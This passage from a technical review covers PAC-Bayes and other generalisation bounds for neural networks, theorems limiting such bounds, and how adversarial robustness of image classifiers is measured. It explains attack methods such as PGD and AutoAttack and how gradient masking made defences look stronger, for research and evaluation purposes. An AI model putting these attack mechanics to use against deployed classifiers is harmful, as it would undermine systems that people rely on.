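Without a learned prior, PAC-Bayes bounds remain several times the test error on easy tasks and far above it on harder ones. At least three features of the usual method contribute to this gap, apart from any looseness that no choice of prior and posterior can remove.

Most posteriors treat the weights as independent. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum, so their difference can be anything. If the sum can vary by only a hundredth of the prior's spread, independent noise has to be that narrow on both weights, which adds about 4.1 nats per weight to the KL divergence. A posterior that let the two weights vary in opposite directions would add the 4.1 nats only once. Dziugaite and Roy suggested finding small groups of strongly dependent weights and allowing correlated noise within each group. Storing all the correlations isn't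 practical, since a network with a million weights has about 500 billion pairs.

The divergence can also differ between weight settings that compute the same function, such as ReLU networks that differ only by a rescaling. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and the prior is centred at zero with spread 1. The displacement of the weights from zero contributes 1 nat to the divergence. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises this contribution to about 50 nats.

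Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, search for the rescaling of the hidden units that minimises the divergence. They prove that, for Gaussian priors centred at zero, there is a single best rescaling and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it. They tested this on fully connected MNIST networks with between 25,000 and 1.5 million weights, and on a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. Merging all equivalent weight settings would in principle give a divergence at least as small, but they found no practical way to compute it.

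Swapping hidden units also leaves the function unchanged. Dziugaite and Roy showed that accounting for a finite set of such symmetries can reduce the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. For a layer of 600 units, this limit is about 3,240 nats, which is large compared with a divergence of 5,144. However, the reduction requires a prior that treats all units alike, and calculating it appears intractable. The random initial weights at the centre of Dziugaite and Roy's prior already distinguish the units, so the gains from rescaling might be smaller with that prior than with one centred at zero.

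Finally, the bound covers only the stochastic network, and a fixed network can have a lower error. In the MNIST experiments of García-Pérez and colleagues, the network at the centre of the posterior had a test error of 9.6%, against 16.3% for the stochastic network. A majority vote over many draws from the posterior is wrong only when at least half of the draws are wrong, so its error is at most twice the stochastic network's. The bound for the vote is therefore double the bound for the stochastic network, although the vote usually performs better.

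Weight noise also lowers accuracy in larger networks. *Escaping Parameter Space* describes an experiment in which adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reduced its accuracy to 67%. A simple classifier that compared images by their activations in the last hidden layer still reached 84% under the same noise. The final layer, which turns those activations into class scores, was more fragile than the layers before it.

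### Bounds for unmodified networks

*Bound to Disagree* avoids noise and compression in the network of interest by moving them to a second network, the surrogate. The argument takes one line. The target network can be wrong on an image only if the surrogate is wrong or the two networks disagree. Therefore

error of target ≤ error of surrogate + probability that they disagree

An existing bound limits the surrogate's error. The probability that the surrogate and the target disagree can be estimated on unlabelled images not used in training, with a small allowance for sampling error. The target can have any architecture and any number of weights.

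Bazinet and colleagues used two target models: a convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.5%, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.8%. Their bounds hold with 99% confidence.

| Bound on the surrogate | Limit for MNIST target | Limit for CIFAR-10 target |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes with learned prior | 4.8% | 28.1% |

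Pick-To-Learn trains on a small part of the data, selected so that it is enough to reconstruct the network. The random-subset surrogate is a simpler approach, in which Bazinet and colleagues trained a network of the same design on a random part of the training data and tested it on the rest. Its guarantee comes from an ordinary held-out test, and it gave the lowest limits on both tasks. By comparison, the filter-norm bound of Galanti and colleagues gave more than 300 million percent for the MNIST target, which was trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

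Some of the excess comes from adding the two terms, which can count the surrogate's mistakes twice. If the target were perfect and the surrogate had an error of 10%, they would disagree on 10% of images and the limit would be 20%. On CIFAR-10, the limit on the PAC-Bayes surrogate's own error was 14.0%, and the disagreement added another 14.1 points.

The method also gave non-vacuous bounds for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates learned partly from the target models' predictions on unlabelled reviews. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose measured loss was 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, whose measured loss was 0.010. The loss cannot exceed 0.18, so the GPT-2 bound is not far below the maximum.

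*Escaping Parameter Space* uses a related method to obtain tighter limits on CIFAR-10. It divides the training data into five parts and trains five additional networks, each with one part omitted. For each network, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a vote among the training images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer. The limit is the sum of three terms: the nearest-neighbour classifier's error on the omitted part, its disagreement with the network that produced the activations, and that network's disagreement with the deployed network on unlabelled images.

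For a ResNet-50 with a test error of 4.3%, the three measured terms were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and allowances for sampling brought the limit to 12.4%. On CIFAR-100, the limit was 44.6% for a network with a test error of 19.4%. The proof is sound, but it uses no PAC-Bayes theorem, and the nearest-neighbour step makes the limit looser. One could instead measure each additional network's error directly on the part of the data it had not seen and add only its disagreement with the deployed network. The nearest-neighbour terms are more useful for diagnosis, because they show whether the network has grouped images of the same class together.

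A claim about much larger networks does not hold up. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million weights. Its method divides the space of images into regions and adds a penalty to the training error. The penalty depends on how the images are spread over the regions, not on the network. In the simplest version, the penalty is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks.

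A lookup table is a counterexample to the theorem. It could store the label of every training image and give a wrong answer on everything else. Its training error would be zero and the theorem would limit its test error to 36.65%, but it would misclassify practically every new image. The proof wrongly treats the training images as fresh random draws even after the network has been fitted to them. The reported limits happen to be above the measured errors, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

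### Comparison with a held-out test

Labelled images held out from training are enough to bound a fixed network's error without PAC-Bayes. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln(20)/(2m)) with 95% confidence, where m is the number of test images. For 10,000 images this is 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. Inverting the binary KL divergence gives a smaller margin when errors are rare, about 0.3 points at a test error of 1%.

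The last column of the table shows the result of applying this inversion to each measured test error, assuming 10,000 test images and 95% confidence. The published bounds have confidence levels between 95% and 99%, but this variation makes little difference here.

| Method | Task | Network covered | Test error | Published bound | Held-out limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | Stochastic | 3.4% | 16.1% | 3.9% |
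| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST | Compressed | about 1% | 11.6% | about 1.3% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | Stochastic, learned prior | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | about 1.7% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, random subset | MNIST | Unmodified | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic, learned prior | 11.3% | 14.0% | 12.1% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, random subset | CIFAR-10 | Unmodified | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.4% |
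| *Escaping Parameter Space* | CIFAR-10 | Unmodified | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.8% |

The held-out test gives the lowest limit in every row. A learned prior can do little to change this, because the PAC-Bayes theorem adds a margin to the measured error even when the posterior and prior are identical. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, that margin is 2.0 percentage points in the square-root form, compared with 1.2 for Hoeffding's inequality.

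A held-out test uses up labelled examples that could have improved the network, which matters most when data are scarce. It also loses its guarantee if researchers choose among many networks by their results on the same test images without correcting for that selection. A PAC-Bayes bound with a data-free prior can use every example for both training and certification. This advantage largely disappears with a learned prior, because part of the data has to be kept out of the prior.

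Disagreement bounds are useful mainly when labels are expensive and unlabelled images are plentiful. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement came from the labelled training set. Testing the target directly on those images and their labels would have given an upper bound on its error of about 6.6% at the same 99% confidence, instead of 17.4%.

### Explanation or certificate

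A bound can be valid and tight without showing why a network generalises. A held-out test is the clearest example, because it works equally well for a neural network, a decision tree or a guessed rule. The objection to learned priors is that bounds that use them have the same limitation. If training on the first half of the data produced a good network, the second half will confirm that it is good, and the small divergence shows only that the network changed little afterwards. Neither result explains why the first half was enough.

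The small divergence contains some information that a test score lacks. It shows that a network fitted to part of the data needs little adjustment to fit the rest, and that the solution tolerates some noise in its weights. This would not hold for a network that had to memorise each new example separately. But the divergence describes the last stage of learning, after most of the generalisation has happened.

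Bounds with data-free priors come closer to explaining why networks generalise. Dziugaite and Roy's bound depends on the solution's distance from the initial weights and the size of the region of good networks around it, neither of which involves held-out data. Their limit of 16.1% shows that the network does better than guessing, but it can't explain why the test error was about 3%. Dziugaite and Roy also had to change the posterior to obtain this limit, and they did not prove that ordinary training leads to such regions. García-Pérez and colleagues think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its present form will explain why deep learning works, because the divergence grows with the number of weights, while the structure that a network learns may have far fewer dimensions.

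*Escaping Parameter Space* describes networks trained on photographs of house numbers with an extra penalty that pushed the activations of same-class images apart. With each of four activation functions, training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse. This suggests that grouping images by class helps a network generalise, although the penalty may also have damaged other properties that matter for new images.

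## Are there limits that no PAC-Bayes bound can pass?

Better priors, posteriors and inequalities have tightened PAC-Bayes bounds considerably, but several theorems limit what further work of this kind can achieve. Each theorem rules out a certain type of bound under certain assumptions. None shows that a bound for a given image classifier has to be loose.

### Uniform convergence

Most generalisation bounds rely on uniform convergence. This means that, for all but a fraction δ of possible training sets, every classifier in a chosen set has similar error on the training data and on new data. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever classifier in the set training produces.

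In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how such bounds change with the number n of training examples. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, and stopped each run once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43, but the weight-norm bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, quadrupling the data cuts the test error by about 45% and makes the bounds more than two and a half times as large.

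Both bounds contain a factor of 1/√n, but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, which more than cancelled it. The distance between the trained and initial weights also grew. A better centre for the prior would not have solved this, because two networks trained from the same initial weights on different samples also ended up further apart as n increased. The cross-entropy loss does not fully explain the growth, because the distance from the initial weights also grew when Nagarajan and Kolter used a squared-error loss. Their main experiment updated the weights after every image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

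### A linear classifier with a nearly vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a task on which every two-sided uniform-convergence bound fails. Each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. The signal is 2y·u, where the label y is +1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian in far more than n dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. After one gradient step from zero weights, a linear classifier has signal weights 2n·u and noise weights equal to the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

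On a new input, the signal moves the score by 4 towards the correct label. The noise changes the score very little because it is nearly at right angles to the noise in the training inputs, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise moves the score about 32 further in the correct direction, because the weights contain that input's own noise. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, its contribution becomes about −32 and the total about −28, so the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong.

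The reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original, since Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound must hold for all classifiers at once on all but a fraction δ of training sets. The excluded sets are the same for every classifier, so they can't include each classifier's own reversed set. Some classifier with a test error of at most ε therefore has an error of 100% on one of the remaining training sets, so the bound on the gap must be at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the bound covers only classifiers that this training procedure produces, all with a test error of at most ε.

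A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units behaved the same way when trained to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

The binary KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes theorem is small only if the training and test errors are close in both directions, even though people use the bounds only to limit how far the test error can exceed the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter use this two-sidedness to extend their result to the main types of PAC-Bayes bound for a fixed network. In the linear example, the floor is close to 100% for bounds that rely on a margin, such as that of Neyshabur and colleagues. For bounds that instead add a term for the change in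 error that the weight noise causes, the proof gives a floor of about 22 percentage points, which is far above the true gap but not vacuous.

Nagarajan and Kolter's proofs do not cover bounds on stochastic or compressed networks, such as Dziugaite and Roy's. They suggest that noise and compression may work by suppressing the part of the weights that fits meaningless detail in the training set. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a small error and a non-vacuous bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that later analyses recovered uniform convergence in similar settings, but only for a surrogate classifier or a restricted problem.

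### Thresholds on a line

Classical theory measures the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible assignment of two labels to those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. A fixed number of examples is enough to learn the class to a given accuracy, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

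Threshold classifiers, one of the simplest classes, label every number up to some k as −1 and every larger number as +1. Their VC dimension is 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers +1 and the larger −1. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for an error below 25% with 99% confidence.

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that the standard PAC-Bayes theorem cannot explain why threshold classifiers are learnable. For any learning algorithm, sample size and number N, there is a distribution of examples that some threshold classifies perfectly, but for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds N or the error exceeds 25%. This is true for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

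The proof uses Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns inside large structures. The theory gives a large set of numbers on which the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples rather than their values. The hard distribution is uniform over this set, with the true threshold in the middle. A successful algorithm must label small numbers −1 and large ones +1, so its probability of predicting +1 has to jump at one of the training examples. Moving that example moves the jump, so there are about as many different posteriors as possible positions for the example, and no single prior can be close to most of them.

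The theorem has limited practical force because the set of possible inputs must be astronomically large. For a finite set of inputs, a PAC-Bayes bound needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as the iterated logarithm of the set's size. The iterated logarithm is the number of times one has to take a logarithm to get down to 1, and it is only 5 for a number with almost 20,000 digits. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) describes a randomised threshold learner whose divergence is at most about log₂ log₂ N + 1 bits for N possible inputs. For 64-bit numbers this is 7 bits, or 4.9 nats.

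That prior is centred on the true threshold, so nobody could choose it in advance. But a uniform prior over all 2⁶⁴ thresholds also keeps the divergence below 45 nats. With 60,000 examples and no training errors, the inverted bound would be about 0.09%.

Knowing the distribution of the inputs also helps. Livni and Moran point out that no single distribution is hard for every algorithm. We could choose 100 candidate thresholds with 1% of the inputs between neighbours. A uniform prior over the candidates then limits the divergence to ln 100, or 4.6 nats. We can also avoid the problem by learning the prior. If we use half of the examples to locate the threshold and keep the posterior equal to that prior, the divergence is zero.

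The theorem also applies to richer classes that contain thresholds. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) shows that the divergence can stay bounded only for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on any learner by presenting examples one at a time, even though some classifier in the class fits them all. It is infinite for thresholds on the real line, and therefore also for neural networks with real-valued inputs and weights. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) avoids the limit by letting the prior depend on a larger sample that includes the training examples, as long as it does not depend on which of those examples were used for training. This gives useful bounds for every class of finite VC dimension.

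### Bounds that must work for every task

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any bound computed only from the training set, the trained classifier and the class it comes from can be close to the true error for all training algorithms and distributions. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such formula differs from the true error by at least about 12.5 percentage points for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

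Suppose we label at random d images that the class shatters. One algorithm happens to be biased towards the true labelling and outputs it, so its test error is zero. Another picks at random among all labellings that fit the training set. The training set contains at most half of the images, so the second algorithm's labels on the rest are random and its error is about 25% or more. Both algorithms produce the same pairs of training set and classifier with the same probabilities, because the true labelling is also a random choice among those that fit. A formula based only on this pair can't distinguish an error of 0 from one of 25%, and the best compromise is 12.5%. A valid upper bound must be at least as high as the larger error, so it is loose for the first algorithm.

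Gastpar and colleagues argue that this applies to weight-norm bounds and to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. In their view, Dziugaite and Roy's bound was informative because it relied on an unstated assumption that training on digits usually leads to a flat region not far from the initial weights.

The result weights all labellings of the images equally, and almost all of them are noise. A bound that is loose for random labels can still be tight for real ones, such as "cat" and "dog", and researchers can check this by computing the bound. The theorem is a more serious problem for bounds meant to explain generalisation universally. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every proposed bound state the distributions or algorithms for which it should be tight.

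Giving the formula a complete description of the training algorithm helps only partly. Suppose the label is a weighted sum of the input's digits, modulo 11. Two different rules agree on only one input in 11, so a learned rule is either perfect or wrong about 91% of the time. Suppose also that the algorithm favours some of these rules and finds one whenever it fits the training data. With fewer examples than digits, a favoured rule can also fit data that a different rule produced. Gastpar and colleagues prove that any estimate of the algorithm's error is then off by at least 45 percentage points with a probability above 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss between 0 and 91%.

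### Small data sets

Most PAC-Bayes proofs share the steps described earlier and differ mainly in the function that compares the two error rates. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) showed that, on average over data sets, no choice of this function gives a bound lower than the Langford–Seeger bound with ln(2√n) deleted. They left open whether that shorter formula is itself a valid bound.

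Deleting the term hardly matters for large data sets. With 60,000 examples it is 6.2 nats, compared with a divergence of 5,000 nats in the earlier worked example. It matters much more with 30 examples. Suppose the posterior equals the prior, the classifier makes 3 mistakes and we want 90% confidence. The Langford–Seeger limit is 34.0%, and deleting the term lowers it to 25.5%, which is also the Chernoff limit, a common simple formula for held-out tests. An exact binomial calculation for the same held-out test gives 20.9%, which no choice of function in the standard proof can match.

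Since a held-out test leaves fewer examples for training, Foong and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out test bounds on artificial one-dimensional tasks. They used 80,000 tasks to tune the learner, the prior and the form of the bound so that the resulting bounds were as low as possible. With 30 examples per task, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than the Chernoff test bounds, but the binomial test bound was the lowest. However, the classifier with the lowest bound had trained on only 12 examples, and its true error was about twice that of the PAC-Bayes classifier with the same split.

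### Learning under attack

Uniform convergence can fail for robust error even when the VC dimension is 1. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives an example with k inputs, all labelled +1, whose permitted perturbations don't overlap. For each of the 2^k subsets of these inputs, it defines a classifier that predicts +1 everywhere except at one permitted perturbation of each input in the subset. No two classifiers share such a point. The VC dimension is at most 1, because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. Under attack, though, each classifier fails on exactly the inputs in its subset, so every pattern of robust errors on the k inputs occurs.

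A low robust error on the training inputs is therefore weak evidence of low robust error on other inputs. Montasser and colleagues extend the construction to a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every "proper" learner, one that must output a member of the class, fails. For any number of training examples, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 12.5% with probability at least 1/7, although some member of the class has zero robust error. Adversarial training is proper if it minimises robust training error within a fixed architecture.

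An "improper" learner may output a predictor outside the class, such as a majority vote. In the construction with k inputs, a vote among any three of the classifiers predicts +1 everywhere and has no robust error. The average robust error of the three can be high, so a PAC-Bayes bound on that average would not indicate how robust the vote is. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the permitted perturbations. The number of examples their guarantee requires could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

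*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) removed the exponential growth. If some classifier in the class has no robust error, reaching a robust error of ε requires on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension. Otherwise, coming within ε of the best classifier's robust error requires on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. Ordinary learning has the same rates. For d = 10, the factor that depends on the class falls from as much as about 20,000 to 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. Omar Montasser independently obtained the 1/ε rate slightly earlier.

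The learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri minimises robust training error separately on every subset of the training set and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. In the case with no robust error, suppose the vote would fail on some perturbation of a training example if that example were left out. Then at least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong at that perturbation, while every classifier trained with it is right. Any classifier that is wrong there must therefore have been trained without the example. A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of error patterns, and comparing that number with the number of subsets shows that at most 60d training examples can have such a perturbation, however large the training set is. Using all subsets is impractical, but a random selection also works.

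These rates are for the worst-case distribution, and on a particular distribution robust learning can still need more data than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a mixture of two Gaussians for which ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows almost as fast as the square root of the dimension. The new rates also give no useful number for typical neural networks, because the networks' VC dimension far exceeds the number of training examples.

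## How is robust error measured, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. If each value may move up or down by up to 8, the photograph has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, too many to check. Researchers can search for a version that the network misclassifies, which is called an attack, or try to find a proof that no such version exists, called a certificate. On a given set of test images, attacks give a lower limit on robust error and certificates give an upper limit.

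### Projected gradient descent

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name it climbs, changing the image in small steps meant to raise the network's loss. One step is

next image = Π( current image + α · sign(∇L) )

where L is the loss for the correct label, and its gradient ∇L shows how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so every colour value moves up or down by exactly the step size α. The projection Π then returns any value that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value of 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step in the same direction would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108.

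This version is for the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change in each colour value separately. For the ℓ2 norm, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the attack follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the change to the permitted length.

PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss while a higher one exists elsewhere. To see how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher peaks, although they could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

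### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why PGD can fail.

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, and this probability depends on the differences between the class scores. Suppose the correct class has a score of 200 and the next two have 50 and 25. The second class then has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with almost exactly this problem, and rescaling its scores alone made PGD much more effective.

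Their alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which does not depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(score of correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example it is −150/175, or −0.86, both before and after the division by 100. It becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

Croce and Hein also introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and, with a budget of 100 steps, checks its progress after 22 steps, after 41, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

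On 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, the most effective version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss gave an average robust error of 45.2%. APGD raised this to 46.0% with the same loss and to 51.5% with the DLR loss, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims for one particular wrong class, repeated for nine classes.
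- FAB, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that alters the prediction, also for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

The attack has no settings to tune except the norm and the size limit, so people who propose a defence can't make it look stronger by choosing poor attack settings, whether on purpose or by accident.

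### Why the measured error is a lower limit

A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can feed to the network to confirm the mistake, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that such an image exists. AutoAttack counts an image as an error if any of its four attacks succeeds, so adding a fifth could raise the measured robust error but never lower it.

A worked example in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the documentation for the RobustBench leaderboard, uses 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network misclassifies 4 of them unaltered, and a simple PGD attack raises the total to 21. APGD with cross-entropy instead causes errors on 19 of the 46 images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered, for a total of 23. APGD with the DLR loss then succeeds on one of the remaining 27. The measured robust error is therefore 42% with PGD and 48% with the two APGD attacks combined, for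 the same network and images.

Results from different attacks can differ far more than this. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face-recognition network with a privacy defence, using an ε of 0.031, just under 8/255. The network's accuracy was 95.0% on unaltered images, 88.8% under Square Attack alone, 0.9% under each of the two APGD attacks, and 0% under all four attacks together. Square Attack alone would therefore have given a robust error of 11% for a network whose robust error on those images was 100%.

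When different kinds of attack agree, the measurement is more credible. For the adversarially trained networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square Attack found nothing that APGD had missed. Agreement between similar attacks is much weaker evidence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested ballot-reading networks at ε = 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the image with any other. No network can withstand that, so accuracy should be 0%. But PGD, APGD and a momentum variant of PGD, which all relied on the same cross-entropy gradients, had trouble with one network design, and the momentum variant left an accuracy of 16% in one case.

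### Defences that only looked strong

Many early defences scored well for this reason. They made the gradient vanish or point in a useless direction, which researchers call gradient masking, but did not remove the harmful perturbations. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the robust accuracy they measured was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%. Some of those papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

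RobustBench, which Croce, Hein and others started in 2020, ranks networks using AutoAttack as the standard test. It generally excludes three kinds of defence that tend to obstruct attacks without removing the harmful perturbations: networks whose gradients are mostly zero, networks that make random choices during prediction, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input. The maintainers argue that, with these restrictions, robustness can mostly be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. They still welcome results from adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack, and aim to show the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved against each network.

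### Current levels

The table gives the best result in Ecosyste.ms' copy of the leaderboard for each of the three main tasks. All the limits are in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Task | Size limit | Test error | Measured robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 6.3% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 24.8% | 57.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 21.4% | 40.3% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training has a test error of 5.2% and a measured robust error of 100%. The best robust error has fallen considerably since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues measured 54%, but an attacker can still fool the leading network on about a quarter of the images. The copy of the leaderboard used here dates from early 2025 at the latest. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same networks in first place for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

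A higher figure for CIFAR-10 is also in circulation. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 186 networks from RobustBench and gives a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the best one, or a robust error of 24.7%. This is the accuracy under AutoAttack alone. The network uses MeanSparse, a method that modifies the activation functions of a network after adversarial training so that they suppress small variations. The leaderboard copy lists what appears to be the same network, with the same test error, at 73.10%. The MeanSparse networks for the other two tasks show similar differences:

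| Task | Robust error, AutoAttack alone | Robust error on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.7% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet | 37.9% | 41.1% |

MeanSparse would rank first on all three lists under AutoAttack alone, but it ranks second, second and third with the leaderboard's figures. A stronger attack probably found perturbations that AutoAttack missed, perhaps because an activation function that suppresses small variations also suppresses part of the gradient. So even AutoAttack, the standard test, can be off by two or three points for a leading network, and 26.3% is the safer figure for the current best on CIFAR-10.

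### Certificates and the interval

Only a certificate can give an upper bound on the robust error. Interval arithmetic, one simple method, replaces each colour value with the range of values it may take, then computes the lowest and highest output these ranges allow for each unit in turn. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction. Randomised smoothing instead certifies a classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

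Certified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the method finds no proof of robustness. It can exceed the true robust error because the method may fail to find a proof even when the prediction is safe. Suppose two hidden units both output the same colour value, which may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the margin is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The margin is always 0.1. Interval arithmetic lets the two units vary independently, so it gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3 and cannot certify the prediction, because the range includes negative margins.

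RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2019 so that its robustness would be easy to prove. At 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, it withstands the attacks on about 32.6% of the test images, and certificates prove it robust on about 32.2%. Its robust error on the test set is therefore between 67.4% and 67.8%, which leaves only about 40 of the 10,000 images undecided.

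This precision comes with a poor classifier, which misclassifies about 55% of the images even without an attack. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation sizes. But interval arithmetic usually proves almost nothing about large networks trained only against attacks, because the ranges widen from layer to layer. The robust error of the leading CIFAR-10 network on the test images is at least 26.3%, but there is no comparably close upper limit.

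A certificate and a PAC-Bayes bound both give upper limits on robust error. The certificate covers all permitted perturbations of the images tested, and extending it to new images requires the usual allowance for sampling error. A PAC-Bayes bound covers new images, but it includes a term for robust error on the training images. Certificates can give an upper limit on that term, whereas an attack may underestimate it.

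### What has to match before a comparison

A bound can be compared with a measured robust error only if both use the same norm and the same limit on perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every colour value has a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. A bound for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, the other common CIFAR-10 setting, therefore doesn't cover the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A bound for that ℓ∞ limit doesn't cover the ℓ2 setting either, because an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a single colour value to change by 127 out of 255. The lowest measured robust error is 15.0% in the ℓ2 setting and 26.3% in the ℓ∞ setting, but the difference is weak evidence of which network is better.

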